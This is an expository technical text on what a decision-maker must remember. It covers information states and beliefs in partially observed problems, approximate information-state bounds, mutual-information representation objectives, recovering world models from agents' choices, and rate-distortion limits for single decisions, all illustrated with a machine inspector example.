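Machine-learning researchers have used deficiency to decide what a learned representation should preserve. Van Rooyen and Williamson considered someone who has plenty of unlabelled data, such as images, but doesn't know which states, experiments or payoffs will matter later. They proved that the most a representation can lose, as a fraction of the payoff range, is the probability that the best decoder fails to reconstruct the original observation from it. This is a reason to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. The total error of several stacked autoencoders is at most the sum of the errors at each stage.

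This standard is much stricter than sufficiency for a known set of states. The inspector's count of positives is sufficient for any decision about the fault, but someone using it to reconstruct the order of the three results would be wrong 32% of the time. Van Rooyen and Williamson acknowledge that few applications need features that work for every experiment and every loss, and leave the restricted versions as an open problem.

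In *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, Banerjee and Montúfar (2018) turned a related quantity into a training objective for networks that predict labels. An encoder turns each input into a random representation, and a decoder turns that into label probabilities. They define deficiency as the extra log loss that remains when the decoder has the best possible encoder. Training minimizes the log loss plus a penalty for each bit the representation keeps about the input. Unlike the earlier variational information bottleneck, this method averages the decoder's predictions over several samples of the representation before computing the loss. With a single sample, the two methods are the same.

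On the handwritten digits in MNIST, using 12 samples instead of one let the representation store about 50 fewer bits about each image while keeping the same information about the digit. Accuracy stayed close to 98.8%. On corrupted versions of the digits, errors fell by 6% to 15% relative to the earlier method. On corrupted colour photographs, the change in errors ranged from a 3% reduction to a 1% increase, averaged over only four runs. Because this deficiency is defined by log loss for one prediction task, it lacks the direct guarantee for all payoffs that Le Cam's deficiency provides.

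*Le Cam Distortion* (Akdemir, 2025) applies the idea to moving a system from good sensors to poor ones. A common approach trains a network to represent data from both sensors in the same way, which can force it to discard whatever the poor sensor cannot detect. Akdemir instead learns a garbling that makes the good sensor's data look like the poor sensor's, and trains on the result. In a test on small colour photographs, this preserved the original accuracy of 81.2%, while a method that translates images between the two domains caused a 34.7% drop. Akdemir's method minimizes a different distance between samples because total variation is hard to estimate for images. The bound on lost value therefore applies only if the learned garbling also has a small error in total variation, which the training does not guarantee.

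## What must be remembered when decisions follow one another

An inspector tests a machine every day, and it can break down between tests. Her record of results and actions keeps growing, so she would like a summary that stays small, lets her choose well now, and needs only the latest observation to update.

### Tracking a machine that can break

Suppose the inspector knows the machine is sound on Monday morning. Each day until Friday, she either runs it or repairs it. Running a sound machine earns 1 and running a faulty one earns nothing, but she sees the earnings only at the end of the week. A repair takes all day, earns nothing and leaves the machine sound the next morning. A sound machine that runs all day is faulty the next morning with probability 0.1, and a faulty one stays faulty until she repairs it. From Tuesday, she gets a result from the balanced test every morning.

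Her "belief" b is the posterior probability that the machine is faulty now, given everything she has seen and done. If she runs the machine, the probability of a fault rises overnight to b′ = b + 0.1(1 − b). Bayes' rule then takes in the morning's result. After a positive test the new belief is 0.8b′/[0.8b′ + 0.2(1 − b′)], and after a negative test it is 0.2b′/[0.2b′ + 0.8(1 − b′)]. With any number of states, the new belief in state s′ after action a and observation y is

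Σₛ b(s) P(s′, y | s, a),

divided by the total over all s′.

The order of the results now matters. A positive on Tuesday followed by a negative on Wednesday gives a belief of 0.13, while the reverse order gives 0.36, because the machine may have broken after Tuesday's test. The number of positives is therefore no longer a sufficient statistic, as it was when the state was fixed.

### Why the belief is enough

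The belief determines the expected payoff of each action today. Together with the action, it also determines the probability of each observation tomorrow, and therefore of each belief tomorrow. On the last day, then, the best action depends on the history only through the belief. The same must be true the day before, since both that day's payoff and the value of each possible next belief depend only on the present belief, and so on back to the first day. Åström and Striebel both published versions of this argument in 1965. It gives the dynamic-programming equation

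Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s) + Σᵧ P(y | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(bₐᵧ) ],

where n is the number of days left, V₀ is zero, and bₐᵧ is the belief after action a and observation y.

On Friday, the inspector should always run the machine, with an expected payoff of 1 − b. On Thursday, running it is worth 1 − b that day and 0.9(1 − b) on Friday, while a repair is worth 1 on Friday, so she should repair if b is above 0.47. On Wednesday, she has three plans worth considering, all of which end with running the machine on Friday:

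| Plan | Expected payoff | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|
| Run on Wednesday and Thursday | 2.71 − 2.71b | Below 0.09 |
| Run on Wednesday; repair on Thursday if the test is positive | 2.628 − 1.828b | Between 0.09 and 0.40 |
| Repair on Wednesday, run on Thursday | 1.9 | Above 0.40 |

Each plan's expected payoff is a straight line in b, so V is the highest of several lines at each b, as it was for a single decision. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, credit Smallwood and Sondik with the first algorithm to use this shape.

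### Enough for today but not for tomorrow

If the inspector has run the machine on Monday and Tuesday, she can have four beliefs on Wednesday:

| Tuesday and Wednesday results | Belief | Wednesday's best action | Thursday's best action after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, negative | 0.03 | Run | Run |
| Positive, negative | 0.13 | Run | Repair |
| Negative, positive | 0.36 | Run | Repair |
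| Positive, positive | 0.71 | Repair | Run |

After any of the first three histories, she should run the machine on Wednesday, so a note with only the word "run" is enough that day. But if Thursday's test is positive, she should run the machine after the first history and repair it after the second or third. With only the note, she cannot tell which to do.

The table also shows that the belief can contain more information than a decision-maker needs to choose actions. Beliefs of 0.13 and 0.36 lead to the same actions for the rest of the week, whatever Thursday's test shows. A decision-maker who already has the best plan could therefore merge them. After acting on Wednesday, she needs to remember only whether to repair after a positive test on Thursday, and after Thursday she needs no memory.

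### Information states

An information state is a summary that the decision-maker can update from its previous value, the last action and the new observation, and that meets two conditions. Sinha and Mahajan state them as follows:

1. Given the summary and an action, the rest of the history does not change the expected immediate payoff.
2. Given the summary and an action, the rest of the history does not change the probabilities of the summary's next value.

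The argument for beliefs then applies to any such summary, which can replace b in the dynamic-programming equation. The full history and the belief are both information states, and so is the current state if the decision-maker can see it. In problems without probabilities, where the aim is to limit the worst possible cost, the set of states that remain possible replaces the belief, as *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) explains. The latest test result alone is not an information state for the inspector, because the belief after a positive on Wednesday can be 0.36 or 0.71.

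These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for optimal control. The inspector can't predict her expected payoff from her note about Thursday, but the note is enough for her to carry out a plan that someone has already worked out. She needs an information state to work out the plan herself.

### From the best action to the whole future

Several summaries lie between the best action and the full belief. Here they run from coarse to fine:

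| Summary | Two histories may share it if | Is it enough to remember? |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | The same action is best now | Not in general |
| Value of each action | Each action leads to the same best expected total payoff | Not in general |
| Bisimulation class | Each action has the same expected payoff and the same probabilities of leading to each class | Yes, if it can also be updated |
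| Predictive state | Every sequence of future observations has the same probability, for every sequence of actions | Yes |
| Belief | The current states have the same probabilities | Yes |

The order holds if the observations include the payoffs. Otherwise a predictive state may leave out something that affects payoffs.

A decision-maker who remembers only action values can lose a cue that matters only later. Suppose someone learns today which of two doors will hide a prize tomorrow, and can only wait until then. Waiting has the same value whichever door it is, but tomorrow's choice depends on the cue. A bisimulation separates the two histories because they lead to situations in which the same action has different payoffs.

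A predictive state can be finer than a bisimulation. If a lamp on the machine changes colour in a pattern unrelated to faults, a predictive state must track the pattern, while a bisimulation can leave it out. The belief can be finer still, because it assigns a probability to each of two kinds of fault even when they behave identically and no observation could tell them apart.

*Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (Churilov, 2026) gives a short proof that the current predictive state, the next action and the next observation determine the next predictive state. If two histories give the same predictions, they still do after the same further action and observation, because the new probability of any later sequence is a ratio of two probabilities that were already equal for both histories. The same construction without actions gives the "causal states" of computational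 mechanics. *Descriptive History Representations* (Tennenholtz, Jeong et al., 2025) replaces sequences of observations with broader questions, such as which of two products a shopper prefers.

We can also start with the coarsest summary and split its classes only where an update requires it. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) calls the result a minimal sufficient refinement of the task's labels. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) shows that such minimal systems exist for a robot's filtering and planning tasks and are unique under some general conditions.

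### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

A belief about a continuous quantity is a curve, but sometimes one number describes it. Suppose a room is x degrees away from its target temperature. In each period a heater or cooler adds u degrees, and random disturbances add noise with variance 1. A thermometer reads x with an error of variance 2. The disturbances and the thermometer errors both follow a bell curve. The goal is to minimize the long-run average of x² + 2u².

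The belief about x is then also a bell curve. Its variance doesn't depend on the readings or the actions, and settles at 1. The controller therefore needs to remember only the mean, m. It predicts m + u for the next period, then moves this estimate halfway towards the new reading.

The expected value of x² is m² plus the variance. No action can change the variance, so the controller can treat m as if it were the true state. The remaining cost from an estimate m is 2m² plus a part that no action affects. We can check this by minimizing 2u² + 2(m + u)², the cost of acting now plus the cost that follows. The minimum is m², reached at u = −m/2, and adding the m² from the current state gives 2m².

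With a perfect thermometer, the best rule is u = −x/2, which has an average cost of 2. The noisy thermometer raises the cost to 3 but does not change the rule. An engineer can therefore design the estimator and the controller separately, which is called the separation principle. With a different cost, the mean would still be enough because it determines the belief, but the best rule might differ from the one for a known state. When several controllers have different information, the best rule may not be linear even if the cost is quadratic.

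### The least memory that reproduces an expert

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, ask how little a program must remember to reproduce the actions of a fixed expert. In one of their tasks, a robot sees which of two sides to grasp and which of two slots to use, then waits. The waiting action is the same whatever the cues were, so it requires no memory, but the robot must still store 2 bits until it grasps the object and 1 bit from then until it places it. If the slot cue were shown again before the placement, the robot wouldn't need to store it.

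Li and colleagues find the minimum memory by working backwards from the last step. Two histories are compatible if they end in the same observation, the expert acts the same way after both, and they remain compatible after every action and observation that could follow both. Any memory that reproduces the expert can merge only compatible histories. If two histories that are compatible with a third are always compatible with each other, the histories form groups, and the current group, the action and the new observation determine the next group. These groups then give the minimum memory, whose size in bits is the entropy of the group given the current observation. Without that condition, merging is harder because history 1 may be compatible with 2, and 2 with 3, while 1 and 3 conflict. The same difficulty arose earlier, when any two of three states could share an action but all three could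 not.

The minimum can be far smaller than a full description of the state. In another task, an object has one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass affects how the robot's arm moves but never what the expert chooses, so the memory needs no information about it. With 512 masses, trained networks stored an average of 0.03 bits while grasping. When Li and colleagues also required networks to identify the mass through the same memory, the networks stored up to 8.71 bits.

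The minimum can be hard to learn even when it is known. In a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 training runs that had to carry two or three bits passed the combined check of memory and performance. The minimum also applies only to the chosen expert, and a different policy might get as much reward with less memory.

### Bellman-sufficient representations

A belief about the environment requires a prior. Xu (2026), in *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, instead defines a summary by what it must determine in each possible environment separately: the available actions, the probabilities of the next observation, the loss, and the summary's next value after an action and observation. A summary can meet these conditions and still be insufficient for someone who doesn't know the environment. For example, past plays on slot machines with fixed payout rates don't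 affect future payouts, so even an empty summary meets all four conditions, but a player who doesn't know the rates still has to remember the results.

Xu therefore adds conditions for analysing learning. The analyst picks an "index", such as which slot machine is best, and the summary must preserve the index's posterior probabilities and the predictions and losses for each of its values. This separates learning what to do from learning everything about the environment. Xu constructs a problem in which GP-UCB, a popular rule that favours uncertain options, keeps trying many options of little value. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the best possible method's regret grows more slowly.

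### Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

To choose actions for a new goal, an agent needs both a summary of the past and knowledge of how its actions change the world (the transition probabilities). Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of an agent that achieves enough goals reveals these probabilities.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input and doesn't randomize. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A goal may offer alternative sequences of steps. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate P̂ recovered from the agent's choices then satisfies

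|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] ).

The proof uses an agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose the agent can see the machine's condition, and we want to recover the 0.1 probability that a sound machine breaks during a day's running. Both goals require running a sound machine 50 times, with repairs in between, but one requires at most k breakdowns and the other more than k. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. The probability of at most 4 breakdowns is 0.43 and of at most 5 is 0.62, so the best agent chooses "more than 4" when k = 4 and "at most 5" when k = 5. Its choice switches at k = 5, which gives an estimate of 5/50 = 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.2 must switch at the same point, because choosing the less likely goal in either case would cut its chance of success by more than 20%. These goals have 101 steps, for which the general bound on the estimate's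 error is 0.047.

Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability. If all actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are. But whether a policy reveals these probabilities depends on which goals the agent faces as well as on how far ahead it looks. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, recovers probabilities by asking an agent to choose between betting on an event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent always chooses correctly, ten evenly spaced lotteries are enough to recover the event's probability to within 0.05.

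This is closely related to Blackwell's demand for value in every decision problem. A single repair problem reveals only whether the probability of a fault is above one threshold, while repair problems with every threshold reveal the probability itself. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, changing k plays the same role as changing the threshold. But Blackwell's result is about knowledge of the current state, while theirs is about knowledge of how states change. The inspector's sufficient statistic did not include the machine's breakdown rate, but an agent that accepts many new goals must have a policy that reflects it. The proof depends only on the agent's choices, so the agent need not plan with an explicit model and could instead use a vast table listing an action for every goal.

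Richens and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions to test a simpler method for recovering an agent's model. With goals at the greatest depth tested, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals. But these agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment did not test whether agents trained without such models acquire them.

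*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that cannot see the state, as long as the goals refer to true states, so an agent might achieve a goal without knowing it. If goals refer only to observations and every state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

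Nayebi's result for partial observation concerns memory directly and requires low regret only on average. Suppose an event has probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and an agent has to bet for or against it. An agent whose memory merges the histories must bet the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average instead of the 80% it could win by distinguishing them. The agent can therefore achieve low average regret on such bets only if it remembers which history occurred or can tell from its current observation.

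## Approximate and learned summaries of history

An exact information state may be too large to store, and calculating a belief requires knowing the probabilities behind it. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a decision-maker can lose by using a summary that only roughly meets the two conditions for an information state.

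### Two errors and a bound

An approximate information state has three parts: a summary of the history, a predicted payoff for each summary and action, and predicted probabilities for the summary's next value. Two numbers measure how good it is:

- ε is the largest error in the predicted expected payoff, over all histories and actions.
- δ is the largest total variation distance between the predicted probabilities of the summary's next value and the true ones, given the full history.

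The decision-maker plans as if the predictions were exact. Solving the dynamic-programming equation with them gives V̂, the predicted best total payoff from each summary. If γ is the discount factor and ρ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of V̂, the resulting policy loses at most 2α compared with the best policy that uses the full history, where

α = (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ).

Subramanian and colleagues also allow other distances between probabilities, with a different ρ for each. The proof tracks how errors build up from one step to the next:

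1. Suppose that from tomorrow on, the predicted values are wrong by at most α′.
2. Today's predicted payoff is wrong by at most ε. Wrong probabilities for tomorrow's summary change the expected value of V̂ by at most ρδ, since they misplace a probability of at most δ and no two values of V̂ differ by more than ρ.
3. The error in today's predicted value is therefore at most ε + γρδ + γα′. If we start from a distant last day with no error and work backwards, this total approaches the number that satisfies α = ε + γρδ + γα, which is the α in the formula.
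4. By the same argument, V̂ is within α of what the chosen policy really earns. The best policy can earn at most α more than V̂ and the chosen one at most α less, so they differ by at most 2α.

The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. If the value estimates based on the summary are ε too low for the best action and ε too high for another, the decision-maker may choose the worse action and lose 2ε at every step.

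### How the bound grows

Suppose the inspector can see whether a machine is sound or faulty. Running a sound machine at full speed earns 1 a day but may break it. Running it slowly earns 0.915 a day and never breaks it. A repair takes a day and earns nothing. The factory has two kinds of machine, which break at full speed with probability 0.09 and 0.11 a day. A label shows which kind a machine is, but the inspector's summary omits the label and uses 0.10 for both. Her summary predicts payoffs exactly, so ε is 0. Its breakage probability is off by 0.01 for each kind, so δ is 0.01.

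With γ = 0.9, she predicts a total of 9.174 from running a sound machine at full speed and repairing it whenever it breaks, and 9.15 from running it slowly, so she chooses full speed. A faulty machine is worth 8.257, so ρ is 0.917 and the bound on her loss is 2 × 0.9 × 0.917 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.165. Her choice is right for the sturdier kind. For the weaker kind, full speed actually earns 9.099, so she loses 0.051.

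The table shows how the bound changes with the discount factor, and what it would be if nobody could repair a faulty machine:

| Discount factor | Upper limit on total payoff | Bound on loss, with repair | Bound on loss, without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.35 | 6.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.81 | 181 |

With repair, a breakdown costs about one day's earnings however far ahead the inspector looks, so ρ hardly changes and the bound stays at around 2% of the total. Without repair, a breakdown costs her all future earnings, so the bound grows roughly with the square of 1/(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.99 it exceeds the most she could earn. The bound is very loose here because she would run both kinds slowly, which is the right choice for both.

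*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives a version of the bound on prediction error that needs only the size of the payoffs, and its δ term contains the square of 1/(1 − γ). Some earlier bounds for merged states grew with the cube of this factor, which Subramanian and colleagues reduced to the square.

### Learning the summary from data

Both errors concern things a decision-maker can observe, so a program can learn the summary without access to the hidden states. Subramanian and colleagues train networks to minimize a weighted sum of the squares of the two errors. The sum has to include the payoff error because the next value of a summary that never changes is perfectly predictable, which gives it a δ of zero even though it records nothing.

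Like a bisimulation, a learned summary can ignore details that affect neither payoffs nor the summary's own later values. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) therefore calls the approximate information state a "self-predictive" representation.

The theory also applies to summaries designed without it in mind, such as the fixed window of recent observations that programs often keep. Such a window is not generally an information state. Sinha and Mahajan consider Q-learning with this kind of summary. Q-learning estimates the total payoff of each action from experience, and under standard conditions its estimates still converge, but the limit depends on how the program behaved while collecting its data. The same bound limits the loss of the resulting policy. They report that adding the two prediction errors to the training of a recurrent network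 significantly improved Q-learning in the larger, more complicated grid-world tasks they tested.

More recent work applies the bound to other summaries. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) uses it for controllers that treat an estimate as the true state. Doing so is optimal in the linear temperature example but not in general. *AURA* (2026) applies the two conditions to the compressed memory of robot policies.

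Training reduces average errors on the histories in the data, but ε and δ are the largest errors over all histories and actions, so low training error alone does not give a guarantee. A summary can be accurate on average and still fail after a rare warning sign.

### Guarantees for the worst case

An engineer may know the limits of a disturbance but not its probabilities, and want to keep the worst-case cost low. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) replaces probabilities with sets of possible values. The summary of the history must be enough to approximate the worst-case immediate cost and the set of values the summary itself could take next.

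They compare two sets by their Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point in either set lies from the nearest point in the other. For example, the ranges 18–22°C and 19–24°C are 2 degrees apart, because 24 is 2 degrees from the nearest temperature in the first range. The error in predicted cost at step t is then at most

αₜ = max(εₜ, αₜ₊₁ + Lₜ₊₁δₜ),

where Lₜ₊₁ limits how fast the predicted cost changes with the next summary. The loss is again at most twice this error.

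Here the aim is to limit the highest cost at any single step, so errors in predicting immediate costs do not add up over time, but errors in predicting the summary do. If ε is 0.5 degrees and errors in the summary add 0.1 per step, the error ten steps before the end is at most 1.5 degrees and the loss is at most 3. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) extends the approach to problems with no last step, using a single error for both cost and summary.

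*Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* tests an approximate summary of history on a problem where a pursuer on a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles tries to be as close as possible to a moving target after six steps. The exact summary contains every cell where the target might be, while the approximate one rounds these cells to a coarser grid. For five starting positions, planning with the approximate summary was three to seven times faster. The predicted worst-case distance was exact in two cases, off by one step in two and off by three steps in the fifth.

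### Which training objectives keep enough

Many programs learn a representation before they know what payoffs they will face, often by maximizing a mutual-information objective. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examines whether three common objectives of this kind keep enough information. The paper assumes that the program sees the full state, has data covering every state, and maximizes the objective perfectly. It counts a representation as sufficient if it merges two states only when each action has the same best total payoff in both, which guarantees that Q-learning can find an optimal policy.

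If Z is the representation, Z′ a later one and A the action between them, the results are:

| Objective | What it maximizes | Sufficient for all payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(Z′; Z, A) | Yes |
| State-only | I(Z′; Z) | No |
| Inverse | I(A; Z′ given Z) | No |

The proof for the forward objective shows that if the representation and action are as informative as possible about the next representation, they are also as informative as possible about future payoffs. Also knowing the original state would then not improve the prediction of those payoffs.

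The counterexample for the state-only objective works like a building with two rooms, two halls and a prize in one of the halls. Each room has two doors, one to each hall. The left door leads to the prize from the first room and the right door from the second. Each hall has a door back to each room. Someone who picks doors at random reaches the prize equally often from either room, so merging the rooms leaves the state-only objective at 1 bit. But anyone who can't tell the rooms apart doesn't know which door to take. In the paper's example, a policy learned with the merged states earned 0.5 instead of 1. Merging the rooms does reduce the forward objective, from 2 bits to 1, because that objective includes the action.

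For the inverse objective, suppose instead that the four doors lead to four different halls. The hall then reveals whether the person took a left or a right door, even if the representation merges the two rooms. Merging them therefore leaves the inverse objective at its maximum, but the person again doesn't know which door leads to the prize. Requiring the representation to predict the current payoff does not help, because it is the same in both rooms. More generally, a representation can maximize the inverse objective and still omit things that the agent does not control. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a traffic light, where the representation might leave out the light's colour.

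They tested these predictions in a simple video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. In a second version, the paddle also has a gripper that must be open. They trained each representation on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent to play using it. They also trained decoders to recover the positions of objects from the representations, and repeated the test with randomly coloured circles in the background:

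| Objective | Decoded variable | Error, plain background | Error, with circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fruit | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Inverse | Fruit | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Forward | Gripper | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| State-only | Gripper | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Agents using the inverse representation learned more slowly and caught less fruit. Those using the state-only representation did badly when they needed the gripper, and their representation recorded its position hardly better than chance. The forward representation worked in every version. Rakelly and colleagues caution that an insufficient objective can harm performance but won't always.

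The forward objective keeps everything predictable, including much that a given task does not need. Rakelly and colleagues left open whether another objective could be sufficient and discard more. The conditions of Subramanian and colleagues allow this for one known set of payoffs, and they also cover agents that cannot see the full state. An agent that must be ready for any payoffs can discard less, for the same reason as in Blackwell's theorem.

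### Predictive architectures as information states

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting the representation of missing or future data instead of the data themselves. Researchers have used JEPAs to plan robot movements. In *VJEPA*, Huang (2026) points out that this work assumes the representation is sufficient for control without establishing when it is. Huang's version predicts a probability distribution over future representations, and Huang proves that these representations can serve as information states. The model filtered out strong irrelevant noise in a simulated system, while models trained to reconstruct the observations did not.

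Training may not produce an information state, even when the representation can be one. Huang's method learns without payoffs, so it could discard a signal that matters for today's payoff but does not help predict the future.

Huang's *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) proposes testing a representation for missing information by checking whether older history still improves predictions when the current representation is already known. For example, suppose the inspector who tracked a machine through the week remembers only Wednesday's positive result and runs the machine that day. The probability of another positive on Thursday is 0.46 if Tuesday's test was negative and 0.64 if it was positive. Tuesday's result improves the prediction, so her summary is missing information.

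The same test cannot detect redundant memory. If she keeps her belief and also the full list of results, older history adds nothing to her predictions, just as if she had kept the belief alone. Huang therefore uses a separate pressure to compress the representation, and reports that experiments on a synthetic process with known dynamics support using the test to detect missing information and the compression pressure to remove redundancy. A positive test result does not necessarily mean that the representation lacks information, because older history may improve predictions only because the predictor made poor use of the current representation.

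### Why probes do not settle the question

Researchers often examine learned summaries with probes. As with the networks trained on wildlife photographs, a probe may fail because it missed information in the summary or because the task doesn't need that information. In the gripper game, the decoder had an error of 0.30 on the forward representation, but agents using it played well. A probe for the true state can fail even on a perfect summary. When the inspector's belief in a fault is 0.36, the best guess about the machine is wrong 36% of the time, and no summary of her observations could do better.

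A successful probe can be just as misleading. Suppose that on Wednesday the inspector notes only whether both of her tests were positive. Her belief that there is a fault exceeds 1/2 only if both were, so a probe can identify faults from this note just as accurately as from her full belief. But the note doesn't distinguish two negatives from mixed results, and if Thursday's test is positive, the best action depends on which of these she saw.

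A more informative approach is to test the conditions themselves by checking whether, for each available action, the full history predicts payoffs and the summary's next value better than the summary alone does. This can show that a summary is insufficient for prediction, though a fixed plan may still work with less information. A finite set of tests can't prove that a summary is sufficient, because the data may not include two histories that need different actions.

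## The fewest bits that support a single decision

We can check whether a summary keeps enough information without knowing the minimum needed. Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with how few bits a sender needs to describe something if the receiver accepts a certain average error. We can use it to calculate the minimum for a single decision by treating regret as the error.

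Let r(a, s) be the regret of action a in state s, and P(a | s) the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. Among all policies with an expected regret of at most D, we want one whose actions carry the least information about the state:

R(D) = min I(S; A), over policies with Σ P(s) P(a | s) r(a, s) ≤ D.

*Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) defines this rate-distortion function for any measure of error. The policy may respond to the state itself, so R(D) doesn't depend on any particular test or sensor. By the data-processing inequality, every representation that allows an expected regret of D carries at least R(D) bits about the state.

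### Relevant information

At D = 0, the policy may take only actions that are optimal in the true state. In *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues call the smallest I(S; A) among such policies the "relevant information". This quantity is zero if one action is best in every state, and it equals the full entropy of the state if every state has its own best action. In *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, van Dijk and Polani (2011) use the same name for the minimum I(S; A) at any chosen level of performance.

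Ties between actions reduce the number of bits needed. Suppose action 1 is the only good choice in one of two equally likely states, while actions 1 and 2 are equally good in the other. An earlier definition had the agent choose at random, with equal probability, among its best actions, which requires 0.311 bits here. Always taking action 1 is just as good and requires no information. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) uses a stricter standard: compression must never change the action that full information would select. When actions tie, the number of bits required by this standard depends on which of the best actions the fully informed policy picks.

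Choosing at random can also reduce the bits needed, even though it never raises the expected payoff. In the earlier example of a controller that could ask, decline or assist, each action was wrong in exactly one of three states. If the states are equally likely, asking in states 1 and 2 and declining in state 3 takes 0.918 bits. Tossing a coin between the two right actions in each state takes 0.585 bits, because the action then reveals less about the state on average.

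Relevant information differs from the value of information, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1966 as the payoff gained by having the information. Polani and colleagues compare two quiz shows in which a contestant picks one of two doors. The doors hide 100,000 and nothing in the first show, and 100,000 and 99,999 in the second. Always choosing the better door takes 1 bit in both shows, but knowing which door it is raises the expected payoff by 50,000 in the first and by only 0.5 in the second. If we allow an expected regret of 0.5, R(D) falls to zero in the second show but is still almost 1 bit in the first.

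### The optimal rule

To find the best policy, we can replace the limit on regret with an exchange rate β and minimize

I(S; A) − β E[u(A, S)],

where I is in nats. A higher β means that a unit of payoff justifies more information. Using payoff instead of regret changes nothing, since they differ only by the best payoff in each state, which the policy can't affect.

Let q(a) be the overall frequency of action a. Mutual information is the average of log[P(a | s)/q(a)], so for a fixed q each state contributes

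Σₐ P(a | s) { log[P(a | s)/q(a)] − β u(a, s) }.

This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(a | s) and the probabilities

P*(a | s) = q(a) exp(β u(a, s)) / Σ_b q(b) exp(β u(b, s)),

plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is zero only when the two match, so P* is the best policy for that q. The decision-maker starts from how often it takes each action overall, then shifts towards the actions that pay well in the current state. At β = 0 it ignores the state, and as β grows it approaches a policy that takes only optimal actions.

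The formula needs q, but q depends on the policy. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gets round this by alternating between them:

1. Choose β and give every action a positive starting frequency.
2. Use the formula to calculate the probability of each action in each state.
3. Average these probabilities over the states, weighted by the prior, to get new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies settle, then record the bits and the expected payoff.
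5. Repeat with other values of β to trace the whole curve.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise the quantity we are minimizing. Because the problem is convex, the process can't get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. The starting frequencies must all be positive because an action whose frequency is zero stays at zero.

For the costly repair problem, with β = 1 and equal starting frequencies, the algorithm gives:

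| Round | Probability of repair if faulty | Overall frequency of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.272 |
| Limit | 0.418 | 0.209 |

The probability of repairing a sound machine ends at about 0.00003. Nearly all the policy's mistakes are failures to repair faulty machines, which reduce the payoff less than repairing sound ones does. The policy earns 0.209 and uses 0.249 bits.

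### Two curves for one machine

We can solve the guessing problem without the algorithm. The expected regret D is the probability of a wrong guess. Once we know the guess, learning whether it was wrong would tell us the state, so the uncertainty left about the state is at most the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong. For D up to 1/2 that is at most

H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

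The prior has an entropy of 1 bit, so the guess must carry at least 1 − H(D) bits. A test that is wrong with probability D in both states carries exactly this amount, so R(D) = 1 − H(D).

An accuracy of 80% therefore takes at least 0.278 bits, which is exactly what the balanced test provides. The one-sided test provides 0.311 bits but has an accuracy of 75%, for which 0.189 bits would be enough. The extra bits give certainty about some faults, which doesn't help someone who only has to guess.

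For costly repair, the best policies almost never repair a sound machine. If we ignore those rare mistakes, earning g means repairing a share 2g of the faulty machines, which takes H(g) − H(2g)/2 bits. Perfect information raises the payoff by 0.5 in both problems, so we can compare the bits needed for the same gain:

| Gain over acting without information | Bits needed for guessing | Bits needed for costly repair |
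|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.108 |
| 0.20 | 0.119 | 0.236 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| 0.30 | 0.278 | 0.396 |
| 0.40 | 0.531 | 0.610 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

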